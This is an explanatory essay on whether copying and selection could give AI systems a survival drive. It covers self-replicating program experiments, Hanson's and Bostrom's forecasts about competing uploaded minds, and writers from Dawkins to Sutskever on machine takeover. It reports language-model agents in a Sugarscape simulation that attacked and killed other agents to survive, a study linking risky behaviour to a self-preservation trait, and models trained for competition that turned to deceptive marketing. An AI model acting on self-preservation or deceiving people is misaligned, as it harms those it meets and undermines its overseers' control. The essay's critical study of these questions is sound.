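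In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The team detected takeovers by compressing the memory, because many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. They happened within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so copiers were probably seldom present at the start.

When the team added one working, hand-written copier to a random memory, copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs. Half the time a lone copier is the second string in its pair, and the first string's code may destroy it. A copier, like a beneficial new allele, is most likely to be lost while it is rare.

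The programming language also mattered. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the team saw no copiers arise after billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the team added them. The shortest copier the team could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant allowed a 25-byte copier, but copiers did not arise there either.

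Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that detects a copier before it has spread. On average, the interacting programs produced their first copier after about 5 million programs. Uniformly random strings took about 29 million, but random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only about 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, but they need it to spread, because a program can overwrite only the programs it meets. When the team blocked interactions that built long chains of copied pieces, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

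In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for a task other than copying themselves. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and assigned each one a polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of being picked for an interaction from 30 percent to as much as 100 percent, but it did not copy the program. Programs that could copy themselves overwrote those that could not, even if the programs they overwrote calculated well. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of polynomials solved fell as they spread. Spiegelman's RNA strands similarly lost genes that they did not need for copying.

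A second kind of copier then took over. It needed only a few bytes to copy itself, which left room for calculation, and it tolerated mutations better. It still displaced the first kind, but more slowly, when Cicala and colleagues removed the advantage for correct answers.

These experiments support the claim about spreading by showing that copying can begin without a goal and that efficient copiers can displace programs with more useful abilities. But programs of 32 or 64 bytes are too simple to test whether something capable of having goals would acquire a survival drive.

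### Language models in a simulated world

Language models, which learn from human writing to produce text, can at least state goals. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed them in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents gather resources on a grid. In the new version, a language model chose each agent's actions. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while each energy source on the 30-by-30 grid supplied 50. Agents could share energy or kill another agent and take its energy, and they died when their energy ran out. The researchers told the agents these rules but gave them no goal.

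With plenty of energy, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers then tested eight models in two harsher situations. In one, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They repeated this test with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." In the other, they told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned it that entering the zone would soon kill it.

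| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Complied despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When the path was safe, GPT-4o-mini complied in half of its trials and every other model complied in all of them. The paper does not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which fits six trials per condition. If GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the added sentence and in one of six with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text and table report opposite effects.

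Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but elsewhere they write of "survival instinct-like behaviors" and leave open whether the models have formed goals or are reproducing patterns in their training text. If a single drive caused both behaviors, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always complied with the treasure task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison, never attacked, and shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. A model may also avoid the poison because it expects to die before it can collect the treasure.

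### Selection and training

Selection within the simulation cannot explain the attacks. Neither agent could reproduce, because reproduction required 150 units of energy and each would have had at most 40 even after taking the other's. Agents did reproduce in the longer runs, but Lewontin's third condition, heredity, appears to have been missing, and without it a population can grow but cannot evolve. The paper describes no trait that offspring inherited from a particular parent. Agents running on the same model with the same instructions saved different amounts of energy before reproducing, but nothing indicates that their offspring took after them.

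The behavior must therefore come from the models' training and the instructions, which mentioned dying and killing. Masumori and Ikegami report similar tendencies in preliminary tests with milder wording, such as "attack" instead of "attack and kill". They attribute the behavior to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. They did not compare models before and after companies' further training, so that training may explain why some models attacked and others shared.

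If this explanation is right, natural selection contributed to the models' behavior by acting on people. Humans who responded well to danger left more descendants, some of those descendants wrote about danger, and the models learned the behavior from that writing. The behavior did not come from some models leaving more copies than others.

An experiment could test selection by putting agents that run on different models in one population and letting offspring inherit a parent's model. The aggressive models might not spread. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a different simulation, in which one agent's instructions emphasized its own survival and reproduction. At step 2 it attacked another agent of its own type as a reproductive competitor, and at step 15 a coalition of cooperating agents killed it.

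*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that small changes in the design of such simulations can alter the results, so researchers should vary their designs and report which findings hold. The Sugarscape study varied some of its wording, and the "game" sentence is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o's aggression would carry over to other settings.

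*Survive at All Costs* (2026) provides some evidence of a more general disposition. It links models' risky behavior under threat to a "self-preservation characteristic" and reports that researchers can adjust the behavior with a persona vector, a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. If these findings are right, training can give a model something like a survival drive, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it without any copying or selection among models.

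## How writers on machines borrowed the idea, 1976 to 2019

Thomas Ray wrote self-copying programs to study evolution. Other writers have used evolutionary theory to predict how future machines will behave. Some cite Dawkins or Williams, while others express similar ideas without citing either. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because the comparison between machines and evolving species is much older than the gene's-eye view. The English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine*.

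### Replicators that are not genes

Dawkins (1976), in the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, asked what would be true of all life, even life based on "electronic reverberating circuits" instead of chemistry. He said he would bet on the principle that all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities. Genes happen to be the replicators that prevail on Earth, but he thought human culture had recently produced another kind, which he called the meme. Memes include tunes, ideas, fashions and techniques that pass from brain to brain by imitation.

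Memes compete for people's time and attention, much as programs compete for a computer's time and memory. Dawkins expected successful memes to have the same three qualities as the early molecules, but he admitted he was on "shaky ground" about copying fidelity, because people usually change an idea when they pass it on. His notes to the 1989 edition give an example of selection among memes: Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but most people now sing "For the sake of auld lang syne", though they gain nothing from the extra words. Dawkins suggested that the hissing "s" and hard "k" carry across a room, so a child who doesn't know the words picks up the wrong version even if only one singer in twenty uses it.

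A meme can also spread when it keeps its carrier from having children or weakens their concern for survival. Dawkins supposed that an unmarried priest might have more time to influence the young than a married one, so celibacy could spread as a meme, although a gene for it would usually disappear. In the 1989 notes he also quoted Keith Henson's word "memeoid", for someone so taken over by an idea that their own survival no longer matters to them.

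By 1989 Dawkins was unsure whether human culture could support a form of Darwinism, but he claimed "almost limitless power" for replicators in general, wherever they arise in the universe. He believed that under the right conditions they band together and build machines that carry them and help them keep replicating. This claim matters most for forecasts about artificial minds, but it concerns machines that promote copying, and such machines need not preserve themselves.

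Dawkins defended the general theory in a 1983 paper called "Universal Darwinism". The Cambridge Philosophical Society's *Universal Darwinism*, an abstract of a lecture given almost 40 years later, quotes its central claim that only Darwinian selection can in principle explain adaptive complexity. Explorers who found complex life on another planet would therefore have good reason to think that it had evolved by selection. The claim supports inferring past selection from complex adaptations, but not predicting from copying that a particular trait, such as a survival drive, will evolve. It also leaves room for machines that never competed to leave copies. The lecturer concluded that adaptation requires variation and selection at some point in a system's history, and for a designed machine that could have happened during the evolution of its designers.

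The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the idea its best-known general form in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he called natural selection an algorithm. He meant a procedure that works in any medium, consists of steps that need no intelligence, and always produces its result if it runs without mistakes. Selection does not depend on DNA, just as long division works equally well in pencil or chalk. Dennett compared selection to a knockout tournament. If 1,024 people compete at tossing coins, one will win ten tosses in a row without any talent for it. The procedure guarantees a winner, and the kind of contest determines what the winner is good at, if anything.

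Dennett had already helped introduce Dawkins's work to readers interested in machine minds. In 1981 he and the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted parts of Dawkins's book as "Selfish Genes and Selfish Memes" in *The Mind's I*, an anthology that also included Alan Turing's essay on whether machines can think.

Some writers extended selection to almost everything that people make or learn. Philosophers call this universal selection theory, and Brey (2008) describes memetics as a prominent approach that draws on it. The psychologist Gary Cziko, in *Without Miracles* (1995), counted antibodies, scientific theories and computer programs among the things that selection can shape. He included selection by people, as when gardeners choose bigger tomatoes. But he pointed out that copying can happen without selection. Copying the early web browser Mosaic to another computer, for example,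 would immediately give that computer a complex ability without producing a new design.

Computer viruses show that programs can copy themselves without evolving much. Dawkins wrote in 1989 that he had once expected harmful self-copying programs to arise from errors in copying ordinary ones. Programmers wrote them instead, and two infected his hard disk in a year. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because some leave more copies than others but nothing produces new variants.

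Dawkins also became wary of loose extensions of natural selection. In a 2008 article, he objected to "the uncritical dragging of some garbled version of natural selection" into every subject (quoted in *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism*, On Memetics, 2014).

### Drexler's machines that copy themselves

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler applied the idea to machines that did not yet exist. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized nanotechnology, by which he meant building things by placing molecules one at a time. Drexler credits Dawkins by name for the idea of memes. His explanation of why viruses exist, that they are "fairly stable and are good at getting copies of themselves made", closely matches what Dawkins called longevity and fecundity.

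Drexler imagined a molecular machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. As long as raw materials lasted, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. He warned that such machines, if they could live on ordinary organic matter, might consume the living world. This scenario, which people called "gray goo", did not require the machines to want anything. Drexler remarked that replicators of this kind might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable, which is the spreading claim applied to engineering.

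He also thought that engineers could prevent such machines from evolving. Cells need some copying errors to adapt, but a designer can store instructions in several copies and correct any that disagree. Suppose a machine's instructions have a million letters, and each letter has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any copy. A single copy then contains one error on average. If the machine keeps three copies and follows the majority at each letter, an error gets through only when two copies are wrong at the same letter, which happens in about three machines per million. Among 68 billion machines, about 200,000 would still have a fault. With five copies, the expected number of faulty machines is below one. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent, which would not be true if a defect in the copying machinery affected several copies.

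Such a design keeps a population from acquiring new traits but does not stop it from growing. If several designs compete, the fastest can still displace the others.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle developed Drexler's point into a design requirement in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They contrast this requirement with the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose self-replicating machine had to withstand some mutations because he designed it to study how machines might evolve greater complexity. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether a design's makers had checked which likely mutations would lead to another working design. Here, too, the borrowing is explicit, since their discussion of selection among machines cites Dawkins on vehicles and Hull on interactors.

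By then Drexler wanted to calm fears about his scenario. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper, announced in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). They argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because stationary factories could do the work. Machines that cannot copy themselves or operate outside a factory have no opportunity to evolve, however many of them people build.

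### Moravec's second takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would take over from living things as the carriers of evolution. He argued that people already pass on much of what they know through culture, and that once machines can think and build other machines, culture will no longer need human bodies. He drew on the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first replicators were clay crystals. In Cairns-Smith's theory, the molecules that became our genetic material began as helpers of the crystals and later replaced them, which he called a genetic takeover. Moravec predicted another takeover, in which machines would displace DNA. Dawkins had retold the clay theory in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), but that does not show that Moravec took his forecast from Dawkins.

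In *Robot* (1999), Moravec was more specific about what would select the machines. He expected fully automated companies on Earth to go on serving people, because laws would constrain them and customers would abandon those that failed to please. He expected machines that left Earth to become self-protective, because they would escape both restraints and could lose their materials and energy to stronger neighbors. His prediction about Earth depends on the laws continuing to work. It also leaves the machines' motives open, since a company that flatters its customers might sell as much as one that cares about them.

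### Yudkowsky on evolved self-concern

Yudkowsky drew the most explicit contrast between people and machines in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), where he asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A person would feel an urge to hit back, because natural selection built that response into human ancestors. The AI might decide to hit back, but it would have no such instinct unless something had given it one. He also treated people's habit of centering their goals on themselves as an evolved trait that an AI need not share. An AI could still protect itself if staying in operation helped it achieve something else.

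His 2007 posts about evolution explain why he did not expect selection to supply the missing instinct by default. In "No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices", he used the Price equation to argue that copying and competition are not enough for evolution. Corporations differ and compete, but they seldom produce offspring that closely resemble them. Molecular machines could copy themselves exactly, but their designers could encrypt the copying instructions so that a single error scrambled all of them. Nearly every miscopied machine would then fail, leaving almost no working variants for selection to favor, and the covariance between trait and fitness in the Price equation would be close to zero.

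Yudkowsky's "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" discussed biologists who, like Wynne-Edwards, had expected groups to evolve voluntary limits on breeding. The American biologist Michael Wade had tested selection among groups in the laboratory by repeatedly choosing the beetle populations with the fewest adults. The beetles evolved to eat more eggs and larvae rather than to restrain their breeding. Yudkowsky used the result to warn against assuming that selection will find the solution a human would find attractive. The same warning applies to assuming that selection for persistence will produce a humanlike wish to live.

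Yudkowsky also cited Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* in another post from November 2007, a criticism of Gould. He took from that literature the distinction between what selection favors and what an organism wants, and used it to question predictions about the motives of machines.

### Machines that never evolved

Other writers drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same biology. They reasoned that if selection gave animals their survival drives, machines that have not evolved will lack them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who relied heavily on Williams and Dawkins in *How the Mind Works* (1997), illustrated the point with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Pinker thought Asimov had understood that self-preservation does not arise automatically in a complex system, so someone has to program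 it in. He wrote that it would be just as easy to build a robot that destroys itself when it malfunctions.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019). They described intelligence as a means of reaching goals, which no more creates a desire to dominate than horns do. In their view, AI systems lack a survival instinct because natural selection did not produce them, so people are free to choose the goals that machine intelligence serves.

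Their best evidence that intelligence and dominance are separate comes from Asian elephants. Females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Since selection shaped both sexes, the example shows that evolved intelligence need not seek dominance. It is weak evidence about self-preservation, because a cooperative elephant may still run from danger.

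Zador and LeCun also wrote that intelligence evolved because it improved the "survival and propagation of the species". Williams's book was largely an attack on explaining traits by their benefit to the species. The mistake does not ruin their argument, which works as well if selection favors genes.

The argument is weaker where it moves from "natural selection produces survival drives" to "without natural selection there will be none". That step fails if anything else can produce such drives. Pinker's wording is safer because he denied only that self-preservation comes automatically, and a designer could still add it. Training can also produce such drives, which probably explains why some of the language models that Masumori and Ikegami tested attacked rivals. Zador and LeCun were right that these systems had not evolved as animals do, but that does not settle how the systems will behave.

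The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by staying in operation. His argument does not require selection. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used similar reasoning when asked whether the AI model Claude has a survival instinct.

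### Sutskever's remark

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that if artificial general intelligences are not programmed correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". He said this in interviews filmed for the documentary *iHuman*. Boudry and Friederich date the interviews to between 2016 and 2019, and the Guardian's *Ilya* made them widely available in November 2023.

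Sutskever did not name a biologist in the remark, and its wording is too general to trace to one. He also left out the steps between selection and survival, including the assumption that putting survival first leads to more copies than other priorities do.

That assumption can easily fail while people control the copying. Suppose system A resists every attempt to delete it and so loses no copies, but its owners distrust it and add only 10 percent more copies a month. System B accepts deletion and loses 5 percent of its copies a month, but its owners like it and add 20 percent. By the formula for a replicator's growth rate, A grows at 0.10 per month and B at 0.15. Over five years, the ratio of B to A rises by a factor of e³, or about 20. If both systems could copy themselves without permission, the owners' distrust would no longer matter, and A might win. Sutskever may have had such a case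 in mind when he spoke of systems that people had programmed incorrectly. Even then, a system that put survival above all else, including copying, would lose to one that took some risks to make more copies.

The writers differ more in what they thought would do the copying and selecting than in their view of evolution:

| Author | What is copied | What does the selecting | Where variation comes from | Drive predicted |
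|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins on memes | Ideas, tunes and customs | Human attention and memory | Changes made in imitation | None; carriers may neglect their own survival |
| Drexler | Molecular machines | Competition for materials | Copying errors, unless designers prevent them | None; the danger is uncontrolled copying |
| Moravec | Knowledge and machine designs | Laws and customers on Earth, open competition beyond it | Redesign by the machines themselves | Service on Earth, self-protection beyond it |
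| Yudkowsky | Genes in humans; possibly machine designs | Natural selection in humans; none by default in machines | Mutation in humans; designers can block it in machines | Self-concern in humans, not necessarily in an AI |
| Pinker | Genes | Natural selection | Mutation | None in a machine unless a designer adds it |
| Zador and LeCun | Genes | Natural selection | Mutation | None in AI systems |
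| Sutskever | AI systems | Natural selection, not further described | Not specified | Putting their own survival first |

Drexler, Yudkowsky and Pinker are known to have drawn on Dawkins or Williams, but none of them predicted that machines would acquire a survival drive simply by replicating. Sutskever made that prediction most clearly, in a filmed interview where he cited no one. People rarely cite sources in interviews, so this is weak evidence about what he had read, but it suggests that the claim probably didn't come from the biological sources. Meanwhile, economists and philosophers such as Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom had worked out what competition might do to future minds. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, later supplied the explicit argument from Lewontin's conditions that Sutskever had left out.

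## Forecasts that competition among future minds will remove what people value

Sutskever suggested that selection might give machines a habit of putting their own survival first. Hanson and Bostrom considered what minds that already enjoy life might lose. They argued that if minds were as easy to copy as software, competition could push them into working for little more than their running costs. Traits that make life worth living could then disappear because they slow growth.

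### How copying drives down wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the American economist Robin Hanson supposed that engineers learn to scan a brain, record the state and connections of every small unit, and run the result as a program, which he called an upload. They could do this without understanding how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works. Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before anyone could write human-level AI from scratch. That order now looks unlikely, since AI systems already do much skilled work and nobody has uploaded a human brain. But his economic argument applies to any mind that is cheap to copy and must earn enough to cover its running costs.

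His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to start without her possessions, spouse or job. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it could earn more than the cost of some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own computer and body. Many uploads would refuse such terms, but if even a few accepted and kept copying themselves, lawyers' wages would fall to about the lowest that any of them would work for.

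As a hypothetical example, suppose that a million lawyers earn $100 an hour, that running an upload costs $1 an hour, and that the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. Copying uploaded lawyers is then profitable until there are 10 billion lawyers earning $1 an hour, which takes a little over 13 doublings. By that point, each lawyer's wage has fallen by 99 percent, while their total earnings have risen a hundredfold. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, estimated that copying an upload might take minutes or hours, so the speed of growth would depend mostly on how fast factories could build computers.

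The English economist Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about ordinary people around 1800, but incomes have risen enormously since then. Hanson thinks this happened because children take years to raise and train, which let the economy outgrow the population. Uploads could work as soon as they existed.

### Which minds would multiply

Few people today would accept a subsistence wage, but Hanson expected typical values to change. Uploads willing to work for less would make more copies of themselves, and the copies would share their values almost exactly. Lenders would speed up this change by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, because those people would be the most likely to repay.

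Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Uploads that copied themselves recklessly would be numerous for a while but would lose out to those that earned a better return on their investments, including investments in skills and leisure. Selection would remove only "frills", spending that does not pay for itself in long-term productivity. He thought children would probably be one of these frills, because a copied adult is cheaper and already trained.

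Hanson also predicted two attitudes to survival that the term "survival drive" does not distinguish. The most common uploads would value life even when it was hard or short, because those that did not would refuse to be copied. But they would care less about the end of any one copy. Suppose a risky venture fails nine times in ten, leaving the copy unable to pay for its computer, and otherwise earns enough for 20 new copies. A lineage that sends out 1,000 copies would have 100 successes and 2,000 new copies on average, while a lineage too afraid of losing copies to try would stay at 1,000. Hanson compared losing one copy to forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, since the relatedness between exact copies is 1.

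Hanson developed the scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he called uploads "ems", short for emulations. He expected most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people, to think about a thousand times as fast as humans, and to live in an economy that doubles every month or so. They would spend most of their waking hours working. Many would be "spurs", copies made for a task lasting a few hours, after which they would end or retire to a slower, cheaper computer. Ems would be poor but would not go hungry or live in squalor, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running the mind that enjoys them.

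### What a small cost does over many doublings

Suppose that one type of mind puts everything into growth, and another gives up a fraction c of its growth rate for music or friendship. After the first has doubled n times, it has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and the second by 2^((1 − c)n). The ratio of the second to the first has therefore changed by a factor of

2^(−cn).

The ratio halves every 1/c doublings, so the time this takes depends on the speed of growth. Bostrom put the current doubling time of the world economy at about 20 years, and the table compares this with Hanson's doubling time of a month.

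| Growth given up | Doublings until the ratio halves | At 20 years per doubling | At one month per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,000 years | about 8 years |
| 5% | 20 | 400 years | 20 months |
| 20% | 5 | 100 years | 5 months |

A disadvantage that nobody would notice in a human lifetime could therefore matter within a decade among ems. The formula assumes c stays constant and growth continues, and the main replies to the argument dispute those assumptions.

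### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced good things and will continue to. He pointed out that the record is biased, because even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of planets, every observer would live on one of the others and find a long history of progress.

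In Bostrom's scenario of "mindless outsourcers", uploads learn to separate mental abilities into modules. An upload that needs arithmetic can rent it from a specialist firm, and it can hire an executive module to manage its affairs. More efficient rivals outgrow the uploads that keep doing these things for themselves. The economy might end up consisting of modules and complexes of modules, some far cleverer than people, without anyone who is conscious. Bostrom considered a conscious silicon mind as valuable as a biological one. He worried about an "uninhabited society", with great wealth and nobody to benefit from it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared such a world to a Disneyland without children.

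He admitted that this might not happen. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, and the most efficient bundle might be about as complex as a human mind. But he saw no strong reason to expect such a result once engineers were free of the limits of biological brains.

In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive drudgery. People enjoy humor, love, games and art partly because the dispositions behind these pleasures helped their ancestors reproduce, but these dispositions might not help uploads do the same. Bostrom called minds that keep such interests "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing, and contrasted them with minds that only maximize fitness.

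In his view, current comforts are poor evidence against either scenario because humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, as contraception shows. He mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group that opposed birth control and whose women had nine children on average, as a sign of what selection could favor if conditions stayed the same.

### Would useless displays survive?

Dancing and poetry have lasted a long time despite having no obvious practical use, and animals also spend effort on displays. A common explanation is that such displays are costly signals. A peacock in poor condition cannot grow a splendid tail, so the tail is hard to fake. Bostrom considered the hope that future minds would keep art as a costly signal, and gave several reasons to doubt it.

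Many displays evolved through competition for mates, but uploads would reproduce without sex. Uploads might also prove their qualities with fewer resources, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. And signals that take great effort or wealth need not be worth having. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs on the American Northwest coast publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth to outdo one another, which showed how rich they were as reliably as a more worthwhile display would.

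Bostrom did not rule out that some displays might keep their value as signals, since an auditor can check someone's bank balance or arithmetic more easily than their loyalty or originality. Even so, selection would preserve these displays only to the extent that their benefits outweighed the resources they used.

### The case for a singleton

Bostrom considered two ways to protect eudaemonic minds. One is to prevent pure maximizers from appearing. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, which would almost eliminate random mutation. But new types could still arise when minds learn, exchange modules or enhance themselves, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies.

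The other way is to change the incentives, which a government could do by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. If enjoying life reduces a mind's growth rate by a fifth, a tax that reduces the maximizers' growth rate by the same fraction removes their advantage. Bostrom preferred this to a ban because it would still allow outsourcing where it was most productive.

He doubted that free markets would protect eudaemonic minds without such a policy. Powerful maximizers might steal from them or get governments to favor maximizers. Some descendants of eudaemonic minds might lose their parents' values. Even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave the expense to the others.

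A tax of this kind fails if only one country adopts it. If the tax makes that country's economy grow a fifth more slowly than its rivals', its relative size halves each time their economies double five times, and leaders who foresee this may drop the tax in advance. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no external rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a self-enforcing shared moral code.

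Bostrom acknowledged a gap in the argument that competition leads to extinction. Unlike plants, intelligent minds can form alliances, and future minds might be able to bind themselves to these permanently. In a struggle over resources, some eudaemonic minds might join the winning coalition and keep its protection forever. He thought this would amount to a singleton reached by a more dangerous route.

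A singleton might still meet rivals from elsewhere. In an email discussion of the paper that October, Sebastian Hagen suggested that two civilizations would rarely develop at the same time, so the older one would win even if it had wasted some effort on enjoyment. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered that the problem was competition between the members of one civilization. The two claims are compatible, because even if Hagen is right that a singleton could adopt eudaemonic policies without losing to outside rivals, the singleton would first have to form.

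Bostrom presented the scenarios as possibilities and did not claim that either was the likely outcome. He also warned that creating a singleton might increase other risks, such as a permanent global tyranny.

### Alexander's Moloch

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought these ideas to a wider audience. In *Book Review* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, he wrote that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else. His best-known essay on competition, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they all value. Once one does, the others must follow or fall behind, and in the end everyone has lost what they valued without gaining any lasting advantage.

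He named the process after a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, he chose the demon to emphasize "the degree to which the system isn't an agent", so the result can come about without anyone wanting it.

One of his examples, which *Quote explainer* reproduces, is an island of rats that spend their time eating and making art. Their population grows to 10,000, the most the island can feed, and after that some of each generation must die. A sect that gives up art to search for food loses fewer members, and eventually no artists remain. An agreement to limit breeding would not have saved the art, for the same reason Williams gave when he argued against Wynne-Edwards.

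Alexander gave four reasons why competition has not already eliminated art: spare resources, physical limits (an owner who denied slaves food and sleep would get less work from them), markets in which firms have to please customers, and coordination through governments and customs. He expected technology to weaken these restraints. For example, an employer could remove an em's need for sleep, and firms might one day sell mainly to other machines. Like Bostrom, he hoped for one power strong enough to stop the competition, and he called it a Gardener.

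Stuart Armstrong's reply *Moloch* (2014) proposed a less drastic remedy. If firms could build workers from parts of human minds that were clearly not conscious, people and ems could own the capital while the modified ems did the work, much as people use machines today. This would need only a little coordination. It is Bostrom's outsourcing scenario with conscious owners, and it would last as long as the owners kept their property. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* accepts that incentives cause many social problems but argues that Alexander's essay is too pessimistic, partly because it assumes wholly selfish behavior.

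Batu El and James Zou tested a similar idea in "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), the paper that prompted the Language Log post. They trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales test, sales rose 6.3 percent while deceptive marketing rose 14 percent. This shows how training for one measure can damage another, although the audiences were simulated and the models did not reproduce.

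### How large the costs are, and when growth ends

The formula 2^(−cn) predicts little change if c or n is small. Hanson's argument implies that leisure is no disadvantage if it makes a worker more productive. Virtual luxuries might make up a thousandth of an em's running costs, and a type that spent this much on them would halve in number relative to its rivals only after 1,000 doublings.

Nobody knows how much, if at all, consciousness reduces a mind's efficiency. In the 2004 email discussion, Jeff Medina held that engineers would gain nothing of value by removing conscious experience from a mind. Wilson replied that human-style subjectivity made a mind substantially, perhaps massively, less efficient than an ideal design. Neither had measurements, and biologists have not established what consciousness does in animals.

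The number of doublings is easier to estimate. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so energy use can double only 44 times before it reaches the Sun's entire output. Over 44 doublings, a type that gives up 1 percent of its growth rate ends with 74 percent as much as an otherwise equal rival. One that gives up 5 percent ends with 22 percent as much, and one that gives up 20 percent ends with about one part in 450.

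After growth stops, the outcome depends on whether types can take resources from one another. Bostrom distinguished between a type being driven to extinction and a type merely holding a declining share, which might happen if property rights are secure. He still considered a declining share a disaster, because maximizers would have used up resources that others could have put to better use. This judgment depends on how much of the total one thinks the good types need.

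In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem by asking whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition, rather than whether human workers can keep up with machines. According to a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he contrasted good values with "locust-like" values that seek growth and power for their own sake, and he assumed that engineers had already worked out how to give AI systems the intended goals. A reader there guessed that leaving agents with locust-like values unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, and added that serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders lacked a strong enough advantage in space combat. That is one person's estimate, but it shows that someone can accept that competition can favor such values without expecting it to destroy most of what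 matters.

### Saving now and spending later

Groups with uncompetitive values could compete as hard as anyone else and act on their values once they were safe from rivals. A mind that values music, for example, would not have to spend anything on music while it competed. The American researchers Carl Shulman (2012) and Paul Christiano (2013) argued along these lines, according to Guive Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

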